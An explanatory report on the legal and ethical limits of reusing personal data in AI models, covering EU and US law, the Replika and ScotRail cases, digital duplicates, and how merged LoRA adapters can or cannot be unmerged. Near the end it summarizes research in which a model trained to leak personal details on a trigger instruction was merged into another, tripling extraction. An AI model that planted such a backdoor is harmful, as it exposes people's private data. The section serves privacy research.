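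Before this judgment, the EDPB asked in its opinion what the company "or another person" could do to identify someone. Lawyers may now argue that a buyer without the register should be judged only by its own means of identifying people. The judgment concerned written comments, so it is still unclear how far it applies to weights.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a relative definition of personal data to the GDPR as part of a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. CED (2026), a paper from the Council of European Dentists, quotes the draft. Information would not be personal for an organization that can't identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. It would not become personal for that organization merely because someone who might receive it later could identify the person.

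The last part would matter most for adapters. Suppose a data broker buys Mara's adapter without the register and can't tell whose it is. The broker plans to sell it to her former employer, who would recognize her work. Under the Commission's draft, the employer's ability to identify her would not alone make the adapter personal data for the broker.

Supporters saw the change as a clarification. IAPP's *EU Digital Omnibus*, a commentary on the draft, argues that the draft's opening sentence only restates what the Court had held for a decade and many authorities had ignored. But Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, said the changes would considerably narrow the concept of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

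The member states rejected the new definition. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a June note from the government then chairing the talks, warned that the definition would make the status of data depend on each organization's capabilities and internal arrangements, and so make supervision much more complex. The note instead proposed a separate Article 29a, which would confirm, following the SRB ruling, that replacing names with codes can prevent people other than the controller from identifying someone. The article would also have the EDPB explain when it does.

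The Council adopted its position on October 21, 2026. According to White, it keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds rules on pseudonymization, the replacement of names with codes. The Council's text also relaxes the legal grounds for training AI on personal data, which is separate from the definition. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February. The institutions can negotiate a final text only after that. For now, Mara's company has to apply the GDPR as it stands.

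### California's AB 1008

California law partly answers the question. Under AB 1008, a 2024 amendment to the California Consumer Privacy Act in force since January 1, 2025, personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as compressed files, encrypted files, and AI systems "capable of outputting personal information".

The California wording avoids much of the dispute in Europe because it depends on what a system can output, not on how the system stores it. Hamburg's argument about tokens would therefore be irrelevant in California. Mara's adapter would probably count as personal information if it can output which tablets she takes. The case is weaker for an adapter that only changes spelling, but the company's record linking the file to her would still be personal information.

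Shared model 5 is again a harder case. Like almost any language model, it can output personal information about somebody, but Mara's request covers only information about her. The statute also doesn't specify how to delete one person's information from a system that thousands of others use. It protects only California residents, and most of its duties apply to larger businesses and those that trade in personal data.

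### When the company trained the model unlawfully

Suppose the company started its March 20 run with the old training set. It would then have trained another shared model on Mara's messages after she withdrew her permission, with no other legal ground for using them. The EDPB describes three scenarios for an unlawfully trained model, and the outcome again depends on whether the model is anonymous.

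| Scenario | Example | Effect on later use |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data stays in the model, and the same company uses it | Mara's company runs the model in its assistant | Authorities decide case by case; the unlawful training may make this use unlawful too |
| Personal data stays in the model, and another company uses it | A travel agency licenses the model for its chatbot | Case by case; authorities ask whether the agency checked how the developer had trained it |
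| The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it | The company can show that no personal data remains | The GDPR doesn't apply to running the model, so the unlawful training shouldn't affect it |

In the first scenario, the company may claim a legitimate interest in running the model. It must then weigh that interest against the effect on the people concerned. The unlawful training counts against the company, partly because Mara would not expect it to keep using messages she had withdrawn.

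The travel agency in the second scenario can't rely on the developer's word alone. It should ask where the data came from and whether a court or authority has found a breach. The more risk its chatbot poses to people in the training data, the more thoroughly the agency should check. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of high-risk systems have to declare that they comply with data-protection law, but the board doesn't treat that declaration as proof. Hamburg, by contrast, holds that a developer's breach during training doesn't affect whether another company may use the model.

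The third scenario gives companies a strong reason to claim anonymity. The board therefore adds that asserting it is not enough, and that authorities can still act against the original training. They can fine the company, order it to erase part of the training set or, in serious cases, order it to erase the model. The GDPR also still applies to anything new the company collects, such as the chats of people who use the anonymous model.

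National law can be stricter. The board cites an Italian rule that forbids the use of data processed in breach of data-protection law. The board leaves health data out of its analysis but recalls a 2023 judgment against Meta on bulk data collection. Under that judgment, if a company can't separate sensitive items from the rest when it collects them, the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set unless an exception applies. Mara mentioned her migraines among thousands of messages about translation, so her company may have needed an exception for all of them.

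## Deciding whether the model may be reused

Mara has left, but the company still has her adapter, her messages in set 12 and the models trained on them. It may want to keep running those models, or do something new with the data, such as building a translation model for agencies. The GDPR leaves it free to do so with anything that is truly anonymous. For the rest, it has five questions to answer in this order:

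1. What did the company tell Mara when it collected the data?
2. What exactly does it want to do now?
3. Did she consent to that?
4. If not, does another legal ground cover it?
5. If she consented and later withdrew, what has to stop?

To answer the first question, the company needs dated copies of the notices and settings Mara saw at the time. Its current privacy policy doesn't show what she agreed to two years ago.

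### What a yes covers

Consent covers only the purposes the company named when it asked. If Mara switched on "Use my chats to improve the assistant", she agreed to let the company use her chats to train shared model 5, which runs the assistant. That consent doesn't cover training a translation model for agencies, even though the company would use the same messages and much the same software.

Under Article 7 of the GDPR, the company must be able to prove that Mara consented. It must also keep the request apart from its other terms and make withdrawing as easy as agreeing. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Planet49, an online lottery company, and held that a pre-ticked box isn't consent. A company whose training switch is on by default would therefore have trouble relying on consent in Europe. An ordinary yes isn't enough for Mara's remarks about her migraines, since Article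 9 requires explicit consent for health data unless another of its narrow exceptions applies.

### Compatible purposes and legitimate interests

If the company does not have consent for a new purpose, it can ask whether that purpose is compatible with the old one. Article 6(4) lists five factors to consider. The table applies them to two new uses of chats that the company first collected to answer Mara's questions.

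| What to consider | Finding faults in the assistant | Training a translation model for agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Close, since she uses the assistant | Weak, since it is another product for other customers |
| How the company got the data | Users expect a company to fix its product | She wrote privately, for her own purposes |
| Kind of data | Includes her health | Includes her health |
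| Effect on her | Small | The model might reveal facts about her or compete for her work |
| Safeguards | Staff see masked samples and delete them after a month | Names removed, though the rest may identify her |

The first use would probably pass the test, but the second probably wouldn't. The test helps less if the company relied on consent to collect the data. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the EDPB tells such a company to ask for consent again for each new purpose, unless another legal ground fits the situation better.

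One such ground is the company's legitimate interests, which it has to justify in three steps. First, it names a lawful and specific interest, such as reducing translation errors. Second, it shows that it needs this data to pursue that interest. Third, it weighs that interest against Mara's interests, including what she could reasonably expect to happen to her messages.

The second step is awkward for machine learning. Mara's 2,600 messages are less than 0.01% of the 30 million in set 12, and the model would work about as well without them. The same is true of nearly every other user's messages. A company can reasonably answer that it needs the set as a whole, but it still loses almost nothing by leaving out anyone who objects.

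In May 2025, in urgent proceedings, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adult users' public posts, accepting legitimate interests as a legal basis. Meta had announced its plan and given users a way to object. The ruling gives Mara's company little support, because people write to an assistant in private. The company must also still meet the separate rule on health data. Mara can object under Article 21, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons that override hers.

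### What withdrawal stops

Mara withdrew her consent on March 3. Any training on her messages before that date remains lawful because she had consented to it at the time. If withdrawal were retroactive, no company could safely rely on valid consent, since any user could later make its past conduct unlawful. But from March 3 on, the company must stop everything it was doing on the basis of her consent.

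The training run for shared model 5 lasted from February 20 to March 15. If the software went through set 12 once at a steady speed, it processed about 1,350 of her 2,600 messages after she withdrew consent. The company could have removed those messages from the unused part of the set and let the run continue. Terms like Anthropic's, which leave a person's data in a run that has already started, are hard to reconcile with the GDPR if consent is the only legal basis for the training.

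Lawyers disagree about whether the finished weights may be reused. Some argue that training ended on March 15, so the weights are like survey averages, which nobody recalculates when a participant later drops out. This argument works if the weights are anonymous, which they always are on Hamburg's view that models store no personal data.

On the opposing view, storing and running weights that contain personal data are also uses of that data, and the company needs a legal ground for as long as it does either. An employee who withdraws consent to a photograph on their employer's website can have it taken down, even though the employer was entitled to put it up. Mara's adapter resembles the photograph, while shared model 5 may be closer to the survey, at least in relation to her.

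Even if shared model 5 contains Mara's data, the company doesn't automatically have to erase it, because it may have another legal ground, such as a legitimate interest in running a model that thousands of customers use. But under the EDPB's guidelines, the company can't switch to a new ground without telling her. If it told her that it relied on her consent, it can't say on March 4 that it never needed that consent. Once told about the new ground, she could object.

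The adapter is easier to judge. The company trained it to give Mara a personalized service under its contract with her. Once she closes her account, the company no longer needs the adapter for that contract, and it would need a separate legal basis to reuse the adapter elsewhere.

### Kentucky's claim against Character.AI

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR, so American disputes about reused data often depend on whether the company misled its customers. In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character Technologies, the maker of the companion app Character.AI, and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is mostly about harm to children, but it also accuses the company of "retroactively repurposing user data" to fine-tune its language model without consent.

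Kentucky alleges that the company hid that it used children's data to improve the model and earn subscription revenue. In long conversations with the chatbots, children had shared their names and ages and talked about their feelings and health.

The word "retroactively" matters in the accusation because users may have written their older chats under different terms. Suppose a user signed up under terms that allowed the company to use her chats only to run the app. A later notice might cover her new chats, but she wrote the old ones under the original promise. In February 2024, staff of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, warned AI companies that quietly rewriting their terms to allow a new use of old data could be unfair or deceptive. To prove such a claim, Kentucky would need the earlier terms, the date of any change and the date when the company took the chats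 for training. The paragraphs of the complaint that make the accusation contain none of these.

Kentucky's new privacy law took effect on January 1, 2026, a week before the suit, and the state invokes it only against conduct from then on. For earlier years, it relies on its consumer-protection law, which allows penalties of up to $2,000 per willful violation. The state also wants the company to hand over what it earned from the data.

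Kentucky asks for an injunction but doesn't specifically ask the court to order the model deleted. The state could therefore win and the fine-tuned weights could stay in use, unless the court decided that the injunction or "other relief" should cover them.

A Character.AI spokesperson said the company was reviewing the allegations in Kentucky's lawsuit and had invested heavily in safety for users under 18 (Route Fifty, *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth*, 2026). Lawyers at O'Melveny describe the case as the first state action against an AI chatbot and expect other states to adapt its arguments (Bloomberg Government, *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, 2026).

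### The Italian decision on Replika

Italy's data-protection authority, Garante privacy, examined a similar practice under the GDPR. In April 2025 it fined the American company Luka 5 million euros over Replika, a chatbot that users can set up as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. The authority explains its reasoning in *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025).

Luka told the authority that it used chats to answer users, on the legal basis of its contract with them, and to develop the model, on the basis of its legitimate interests. For development, it collected users' reactions to messages, such as "love" or "meaningless", their ratings of whole conversations, and snippets of chat for context. It removed names, addresses and similar identifiers, shuffled the snippets, and maintained that it therefore used no personal data to develop the model.

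That argument has two weak points. The data is still personal when the company removes the names, so the company needs a legal ground for that step even if the result is anonymous. The remaining details may also still identify someone.

The authority decided neither point. It examined which legal grounds Luka had identified by February 2, 2023, the day the authority ordered a temporary block on the service in Italy. The privacy policy in force that day mentioned contract, consent and other legal authorization in general terms, but didn't link them to particular uses or distinguish developing the model from answering users. Luka later submitted a risk assessment that named legitimate interests as the ground for development, but the document had no date and didn't go through the three steps.

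Garante privacy therefore found that Luka had failed to identify a legal ground for its uses of the data, including training. It also found failings in what Luka told users and in its age checks. Luka's privacy policy of February 2024 listed a legal ground for each use, and Garante privacy considered that this remedied the failure to identify one. Its published orders concern the privacy policy and the age checks, not the model.

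The authority left the question of whether legitimate interests can justify training Replika on its users' chats to a separate inquiry. It announced that inquiry in May 2025 in Garante privacy's *AI* (2025) and asked Luka what data it had used and whether it had made that data anonymous. The fine is therefore a precedent for requiring companies to decide on a legal ground before training starts and tell users what it is. Another company can't cite it as proof that such training is allowed or forbidden.

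The decision was under appeal when the authority published it. In March 2026 a Rome court annulled the same authority's 15-million-euro fine against OpenAI, almost entirely on a point of procedure, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine* (2026). The OpenAI ruling doesn't show whether Luka's ground for training is valid.

### The ScotRail announcer

The Scottish voice artist Gayanne Potter had signed a contract, so her position was harder than that of someone who had never been asked. In 2021 she made recordings for ReadSpeaker, a Swedish speech-technology company. In 2025 Scotland's public rail operator, ScotRail, introduced a synthetic announcer called Iona, and Potter recognized the voice as her own. She asked for it to be removed from the trains, according to BBC News' *'Stop using my voice'*.

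Potter had recorded scripts for visually impaired people and said she didn't know the contract allowed ReadSpeaker to sell her voice as part of an AI system years later. ReadSpeaker answered that a "very clear contract" allowed it to use synthesized voices for businesses and organizations. But Classic FM's *Voiceover artist Gayanne Potter urging ScotRail to remove her voice* reports that Sky News had seen correspondence in which the company seemed to assure her agents it would never sell the recordings to anyone else.

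Both statements could be true, because a company can license a voice model without selling the recordings used to make it. But someone who is told that her recordings won't be sold may well think that nobody else will get her voice.

Consent under Potter's contract also differs from consent under data-protection law. A performer who licenses her recordings usually can't cancel the license just because she regrets it, while a person who consents under data-protection law can withdraw at any time. Recordings of an identifiable person's voice are personal data in the United Kingdom too. But if ReadSpeaker relied on the contract or its legitimate interests, Potter had no data-protection consent to withdraw, though she could object or dispute what the contract meant.

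ScotRail at first told Potter that the matter was between her and ReadSpeaker. On June 5, Scotland's First Minister, John Swinney, said that ScotRail was working to put it right (Bussey, 2025, *Company forced to fix AI train announcer*). In December, ScotRail launched another synthetic announcer, using the voice of an employee, Vannessa Sloan (Claridge, 2025, *ScotRail launches new AI announcer*). ScotRail also made this one with ReadSpeaker. It planned to introduce the new voice on its Class 380 trains first and replace the earlier announcer, Iona, more widely in 2026, Rail Technology Magazine reports.

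ScotRail made the change after public criticism, so the outcome doesn't show what the contract allowed. Taking Iona off the trains also doesn't delete the voice model, and ReadSpeaker could license it to another customer unless it has agreed not to.

California's AB 2602, in force since January 2025, targets vague contracts of this kind. A company may be unable to enforce a term that lets it replace someone's work with a digital replica of their voice or likeness. This applies if the term lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and neither a lawyer nor a union negotiated the replica rights. A Californian in Potter's position could argue that "businesses and organisations" describes the customers rather than the uses.

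### Models of people who have died

If Mara dies, nobody can ask her about a new use of the model. The GDPR leaves dead people's data to national law, and US states have separate laws on digital replicas.

| Law | What it provides | For how long after death |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, Data Protection Act | The GDPR's rules continue to apply | 10 years |
| France, Data Protection Act | People can leave instructions on keeping, erasing or passing on their data | As the instructions provide |
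| Italy, Privacy Code | Relatives and others with a good reason can use the dead person's rights, including erasure | No fixed period |
| California, AB 1836 | Heirs can sue over unauthorized replicas of a dead personality's voice or likeness in films and recordings | 70 years |
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Heirs control commercial use of a person's name, likeness and voice, including a simulated voice | 10 years, and longer if they keep using it |

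The two American laws would do little for Mara's family. California's covers only people whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died. Both laws are mainly about how a person looks and sounds, and her adapter reproduces neither. Tennessee's law might apply if the company sold the adapter under her name, but probably not if it sold the same file as "Patent Translator 12".

In Italy, Mara's brother could ask the company to erase the adapter for family reasons, even if another relative wanted to keep it. Italian law lets a person forbid such requests for online services, but she would have had to do so in writing before she died. Anywhere in the EU, he could also use his own rights to ask the company to remove the quarrel, but those rights wouldn't give him control over her translations.

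### Models of people who have left a job

A living former employee keeps her rights, but consent is a poor basis for her employer's use of her data, because the EDPB considers most employees unable to refuse their employer freely. An employer that trains an adapter on Mara's translations will therefore usually have to rely on legitimate interests, and it should weigh those interests against hers again when she leaves. The adapter that helped her write faster would then do part of her job, in her style, without her. That use affects her more, and she had less reason to expect it.

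The employer may own the copyright in her translations, but that doesn't give it a legal ground for using the personal data in them. A less intrusive option is to keep the finished translations and build a glossary from them. Another is to train a model on the whole team's work after removing private remarks. Either would preserve the agreed term for "abutment screw" without keeping a model that imitates one translator.

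A German employee agreed in writing to appear in a promotional film, but wanted the firm to stop using it after he left. In February 2015, the Federal Labour Court held that his consent hadn't ended with his job and that he needed a plausible reason to withdraw it. The GDPR now lets people withdraw consent without a reason. The film was also fixed and showed him only briefly, whereas an adapter can keep producing new letters in a former employee's style.

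If Sloan, its new announcer, leaves, ScotRail may have to decide whether to keep using her voice on its trains. She and ScotRail could settle that in advance, including whether it would go on paying her and who could approve new announcements.

### When a digital duplicate is acceptable

A company may have a legal right to use a model that imitates someone and still wrong that person by using it. In their 2024 paper *The ethics of personalised digital duplicates*, the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm propose a minimal standard. They define a digital duplicate as a partial, at least semi-autonomous recreation of a real person in digital form. On their principle, making and using one is permissible if:

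- the person has given informed consent to its creation and continuing use;
- it has at least some positive value;
- people who deal with it know what it is;
- someone has taken suitable steps against harm;
- the situation doesn't call for the real person's presence.

An employer that kept Mara's adapter might satisfy most of these principles. The adapter saves work, and the employer could tell clients about it and check that no answer mentions migraines. Translating a patent doesn't require Mara herself, though a client whose husband has died might feel cheated by a condolence letter from her adapter. The main obstacle is consent. Mara agreed to a tool that would help her at work, and under the consent principle that agreement isn't enough for continued use after she leaves.

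Some would call the consent condition too strict, because it would stop an archive from building a talking model of an eighteenth-century diarist whom nobody asked. A defender can answer that consent matters less once the people who knew the person have died. Mara's friends and clients are alive, and a model that speaks as her can affect what they believe about her. Nobody who knew the diarist is still alive, so an archive might reasonably proceed with good labels and expert advice. This reply makes the need for consent a matter of degree, which is harder to apply than a fixed list of conditions.

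Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, in their 2024 paper *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, look at duplicates of the dead and add the people who must live with them. They separate the "data donor", whose data goes into the duplicate, from the "data recipient", who has the data after the death, and the "service interactant", who talks to the result. They then work through three invented products:

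- A woman makes a chatbot of her grandmother, who never agreed to it. After the free trial, it slips advertisements into its conversation in the grandmother's manner.
- A dying mother leaves a chatbot for her young son, and it begins to confuse him about whether he will see her again.
- A father secretly buys a 20-year subscription to a chatbot of himself for his adult children. One of them doesn't want it but can't cancel, because the contract was his.

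They derive from such cases a principle of mutual consent, which requires both the donor and the people meant to use the duplicate to agree. They also recommend that companies admit only adults and offer a dignified way to retire a duplicate, so that relatives don't feel they are killing someone.

This gives the living a veto over a dead person's wishes. The father's wish concerned other people's lives as well as his own data, so although he can permit a company to imitate him, he can't oblige his daughter to listen, just as he could leave her letters but not make her open them. The veto may still seem unfair to him, since he paid for the subscription.

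A harder problem is that mutual consent leaves out people who appear in the data but neither provided it nor use the product. Mara might agree to a posthumous duplicate, and her closest friend might want to talk to it. Her brother has not agreed to anything, yet the duplicate could repeat her side of their quarrel for years. A right to have certain subjects removed would help him more than a right to decline to talk to the duplicate.

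The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that some interests survive the person who had them. Mara may care today whether a company uses her manner to sell painkillers after her death, just as people care what happens to their children or their reputation. Someone who thinks the dead have no claim, since nothing that happens now can hurt them, can still support the consent rule for the sake of the living. People may write more guardedly if they expect a company to take over their voice when they die.

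### Consent to uses nobody has invented

Informed consent seems to require that a person understand what she is agreeing to. When Potter made her recordings in 2021, she could hardly have foreseen Iona. If a person must understand each particular use, then no consent form, however long, can secure informed consent to all future uses of a duplicate.

Defenders of open-ended consent usually argue that people often grant open-ended powers and understand well enough what they are doing. Someone who grants a power of attorney doesn't know which bills the attorney will pay, and donors to medical tissue banks often give broad consent to research that nobody has planned yet. In both cases, people understand who will decide, for what kind of purpose and under whose supervision. The GDPR's preamble similarly allows people to consent to an area of scientific research if the research's purpose can't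 be fully known in advance.

Tissue banks are an imperfect comparison. An ethics committee normally reviews new projects on donated tissue, whereas a company's product team may be the only body to review a new use of Mara's adapter. The adapter can also address people in Mara's manner, which a tissue sample can't do. And outside scientific research, the GDPR requires consent to be specific, so ticking a box marked "any future product" would not be valid consent in Europe, even if Mara did it willingly.

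The company could instead ask her again before each new use. This works well while she is alive and reachable, and it takes little extra effort if the company already emails her. The company must treat silence as a no, or it will again have blanket permission. After her death, someone else has to answer. A relative may know her wishes, but may also be grieving or stand to earn money from the duplicate.

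Mara can reduce these difficulties by setting limits while she still uses the service. She could allow the adapter to finish translations already in progress, name a colleague to decide about similar work, exclude advertising and private letters, and set a date for deletion. She can also refuse any product she hasn't approved, without having to foresee each one.

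## What happens when personal adapters are merged or shared

Mara translates dental patents, and her adapter has learned how she likes her drafts. The company could combine it with other adapters to help the next translator who signs up. What the adapter learned would then no longer be confined to one file under her account number. Whether the company could remove that information would depend on the calculation it used to combine the adapters.

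### Why companies reuse adapters

One reason to merge or share personal adapters is to help new users. Someone who has sent ten messages hasn't written enough to train a good adapter, but other people's adapters may already contain corrections that suit the new user.

Training a separate adapter for each user also takes a lot of processor time. *Personalized Pieces* (Tan, Liu and Jiang, 2024) reports that training one user's adapter to predict product ratings took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. At that speed, Mara's company would need 139 days of processor time for its 10,001 users. Storage matters less at this size, since 10,001 adapters like hers take up about 84 gigabytes, which would fit on a laptop.

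Developers also merge models to improve a shared one. A merged model can combine the skills of several specialized models and may handle unfamiliar input better, according to *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025). Merging a fine-tuned model with its original can also restore general skills, according to *Model Merging* (2026). Developers did this for a model that had become worse at following instructions after training on animal sounds. Merging doesn't require the original training data, so it appeals to companies that can't pool their users' chats.

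### Borrowing pieces of other people's adapters

Personalized Pieces, or Per-Pcs, builds adapters for new users from parts of other people's. Tan, Liu and Jiang call each pair of LoRA matrices, B and A, a piece. Their system works as follows:

1. Software groups users with similar histories and picks the most active user in each of 50 groups as a "sharer", from among those who agree to share.
2. The company trains an adapter for each sharer. It then trains a gate for each piece, a list of numbers that indicates what kind of text the piece suits.
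3. For a new user, the software runs their history through the model, compares the model's internal numbers with the gates at each layer, and picks the best matches.
4. It adds the chosen pieces together as a weighted sum, w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂ and so on. It stores only the weights and which sharers the pieces came from.

A new user's adapter can be assembled from pieces of other users' adapters, without any training of its own. In tests with 100 users and a 7-billion-weight Llama-2, the borrowed pieces achieved on average 99.28% of the performance of separately trained adapters on classification tasks. They needed about a thirty-eighth of the storage and a seventh of the computation. They predicted product ratings as well as separately trained adapters did, but tagged 41.0% of movies correctly, compared with 46.3% for separately trained adapters and 34.0% without personalization. They did relatively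 well for users with fewer than 20 past items.

The researchers argue that this protects the sharers because each can share only part of an adapter. Sharing 20% of the numbers worked about as well as sharing all of them. But a fifth of Mara's adapter is about 840,000 numbers trained only on her messages, and the experiments measured accuracy, time and storage, not what an attacker could learn from the pieces. *An Empirical Study on the Resilience of Partial Merging* found weaknesses in a similar arrangement, in which owners merge some layers of their models and keep the rest private, but it studied attempts to copy a model's abilities, not to recover its training data.

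Mara would probably be a sharer, since the system picks the most active users. If she left, the company could delete her pieces, find who had borrowed them, and rebuild those users' adapters from the other 49 sharers' pieces. This would be far easier than removing her from shared weights, as long as the company hadn't merged the assembled adapters into other models. But Tan, Liu and Jiang first fine-tuned the underlying model on data from a quarter of the users and merged that adapter into its weights, so those users have no separate piece to delete.

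### Generating or combining adapters when needed

Later systems can work without a pool of pieces. Like DPPM, *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) uses a hypernetwork, a network that generates adapters from users' histories. It works even for users who weren't in its training data. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) generates the adapter on the user's own device, so the company might never hold Mara's adapter. But the developer still has to train the hypernetwork, and anyone whose data it uses for training has influenced weights that serve every user.

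A company can also combine adapters temporarily, only while the model answers a question. Schneider and colleagues' system stores each user's personal adapter in a deletable file and combines it with shared expert adapters for each question. FDLoRA, described in *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025), instead uses one adapter for personal knowledge and another for what users have in common. Deleting a user's personal adapter would not remove their influence on the common one.

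### Undoing an equal average

Merged model 2 is a permanent merge. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs*, give the usual formula:

merged weights = original weights + λ₁ × change₁ + λ₂ × change₂ + …

Each change is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the original model's weights, which for an adapter equals BA. Averaging 50 adapters equally sets every λ to 1/50. The table shows one weight as an example, with invented values.

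| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original weight | | 0.2000 |
| Mara's change | | +0.0500 |
| Sum of the other 49 changes | | +0.4900 |
| Merge all 50 | 0.2000 + 0.5400/50 | 0.2108 |
| Subtract Mara's share | 0.2108 − 0.0500/50 | 0.2098 |
| Rescale the remaining change | 0.2000 + 0.0098 × 50/49 | 0.2100 |

The last figure is exactly the average of the other 49 adapters. The calculation requires Mara's adapter, so the company should undo the merge before deleting it. If the company deletes the adapter first, as a routine for closing accounts might, it will no longer know what to subtract. It could average the other 49 again, but only if it still has them all, and some of those users may have left too.

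Deleting her adapter may not even get rid of it. Anyone with the original model, the merged model and the other 49 adapters can calculate what it did:

Mara's change = 50 × (merged weight − original weight) − sum of the other 49 changes

In the example, this gives 50 × 0.0108 − 0.49 = 0.05.

Rounding can make both calculations inaccurate. Companies often store each number in a model in two bytes. In bfloat16, a common two-byte format, the values that can be stored near 0.2 are about 0.001 apart, which is as large as Mara's entire share of this weight. Recomputing the average from the other 49 adapters avoids the problem.

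Even exact subtraction removes only what the adapter added. If the adapter had been merged into shared model 5, subtracting it would leave whatever that model had already learned from her chats.

### Merges that subtraction can't undo

Adapters often change the same weight in opposite directions, so their changes can cancel out in a plain average. TIES, a widely used merging method, is designed to prevent this. It first keeps only the largest changes from each adapter. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes and averages only those with the same sign as the total.

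Suppose the changes from four adapters survive the trimming:

| | Mara | User B | User C | User D | Total | Merged change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Mara | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.035 |
| Without Mara | | +0.01 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.025 |

When Mara's adapter is included, the software averages the two positive changes. Her share of the result is 0.03, so subtracting it leaves 0.005, which becomes 0.01 after rescaling. Merging without her adapter would give −0.025, so the subtraction produces the wrong size and the wrong sign. Her change also determined which other users' changes counted, and the company can correct that only by merging the other adapters again.

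Trimming without such a vote is easier to reverse. The company has to subtract the trimmed version of Mara's adapter, since subtracting the whole adapter would remove changes the company never added. DARE, another method, drops changes at random and enlarges the rest, so the company would need a record of which changes it dropped. Developers have a good reason to trim, because *MergeBench* (2025) found that trimming and small values of λ tend to preserve the original model's general knowledge, although DARE's random dropping did this less well.

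Further training also prevents exact subtraction, because every training step starts from weights that already include Mara's share. Suppose the company trains the merged model on new data, which moves the weight from the first example halfway toward 0.5. The weight goes from 0.2108 to 0.3554, but without Mara it would have gone from 0.2100 to 0.3550. Subtracting 0.0008 would have been correct before this training. Now it gives 0.3546, which is 0.0004 too low and no closer to the correct value than the uncorrected weight. In a real model, the effect of each step on her share is much harder to follow, so the company would have to merge the other 49 adapters and repeat the training.

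### Averaging the two LoRA factors separately

Some merges average all the B matrices and all the A matrices, then multiply the two averages. For two adapters, this gives:

((B₁ + B₂)/2) × ((A₁ + A₂)/2) = (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)/4

The last two products are cross terms. Each multiplies a matrix from one person's adapter by a matrix from another's, which produces a correction that nobody trained. With 50 adapters, 2,450 of the 2,500 products are cross terms. At least one of Mara's matrices appears in 99 of the products, but her own product, BA, has a weight of 1/2,500 instead of 1/50.

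The cross terms can cancel a correction that both adapters make. Suppose each matrix is a single number, with B = 2 and A = 3 for one user and B = −2 and A = −3 for another. Both adapters make the same correction, BA = 6. But the average B and the average A are both zero, so the merged correction is zero.

Developers may still choose this method because the merged adapter is no larger than one of the originals. An exact average of 50 adapters of rank 8 can have a rank of 400, so storing it as an adapter could take as much space as all 50.

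If the company still has the averaged B and A, it can remove Mara's contribution by subtracting a fiftieth of her B and A from the respective averages, then multiplying both results by 50/49. This doesn't work if the company kept only the product of the averages, because many different pairs of matrices have the same product. The merge record should specify which calculation the software performed, since "average of 50 adapters" could describe more than one calculation.

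### Privacy tests on merged models

Even if the company can't undo a merge, the merge may have reduced the model's memorization of each person's data. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 on different sets of news articles, a third of which were common to every set, and then averaged the models. They measured memorization by comparing how well a model and the original GPT-2 predict a text. A score of 1 means they predict it equally well, and a lower score means more memorization. The last column below is calculated from the perplexities they report.

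| Models averaged | Articles only one model trained on | Articles all models trained on | New articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.28 |

Each model added to the average weakened memorization of the unshared articles but didn't eliminate it. With four models, these articles scored 0.76 and new ones about 1.28, a gap that a membership test could use. Memorization of articles that all the models had trained on hardly weakened. A single model trained on all four sets together scored 0.35 on the unshared articles and 0.36 on the shared ones. Averaging protected the unshared articles better than this pooled training did, but the shared ones worse.

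In a merge of 50 adapters, a remark that only Mara made would probably fade further. Her quarrel might fade less if her brother's adapter is also in the merge.

When Guo and colleagues merged just two models, one of which they had fine-tuned on private text, personal details became harder to extract but membership inference hardly changed. To test extraction, they gave the model the words before a personal detail and checked whether it supplied the detail. With Enron emails and a Llama model of 3 billion weights, this worked 17.4% of the time before the merge and 10.9% after it. The rate also fell for the three other models and two other datasets they tried. For membership inference on news articles, the same Llama model had an AUC of 0.751 before the merge and 0.752 after it. The two results are compatible because extraction requires the model to produce the right words, whereas membership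 inference requires only a slightly lower loss on the training text.

The researchers built the second model in these merges as an attack, training it to fill in missing personal details when given a particular instruction. The merged model inherited this ability. With that instruction, they recovered 27.4% of the details in the Enron emails, compared with 3.3% before the merge. Merging with an ordinary specialized model had no such effect. The attack worked best with TIES, probably because it preserves each model's abilities better than a plain average. Someone who got a malicious adapter into merged model 2 might try the same attack, though one adapter in 50 would have much less influence than one model in two.

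Most developers want merging to preserve what each model learned. *FREE-Merging* (2024) treats the loss of specific abilities as a problem to solve. In its tests on eight language tasks, merged models averaged 64.0 points with the TIES method and 80.2 with the paper's own. A method that better preserves Mara's style might also preserve more of her sentences.

The risk can also rise for some people even when the average risk falls. Iwahana, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *モデル合成に対するプライバシーリスク評価*, studied a method that rearranges the units of separately trained networks so that they match before merging. The method made most of the training data harder to detect, but some became easier to detect with an attack designed for such merges.

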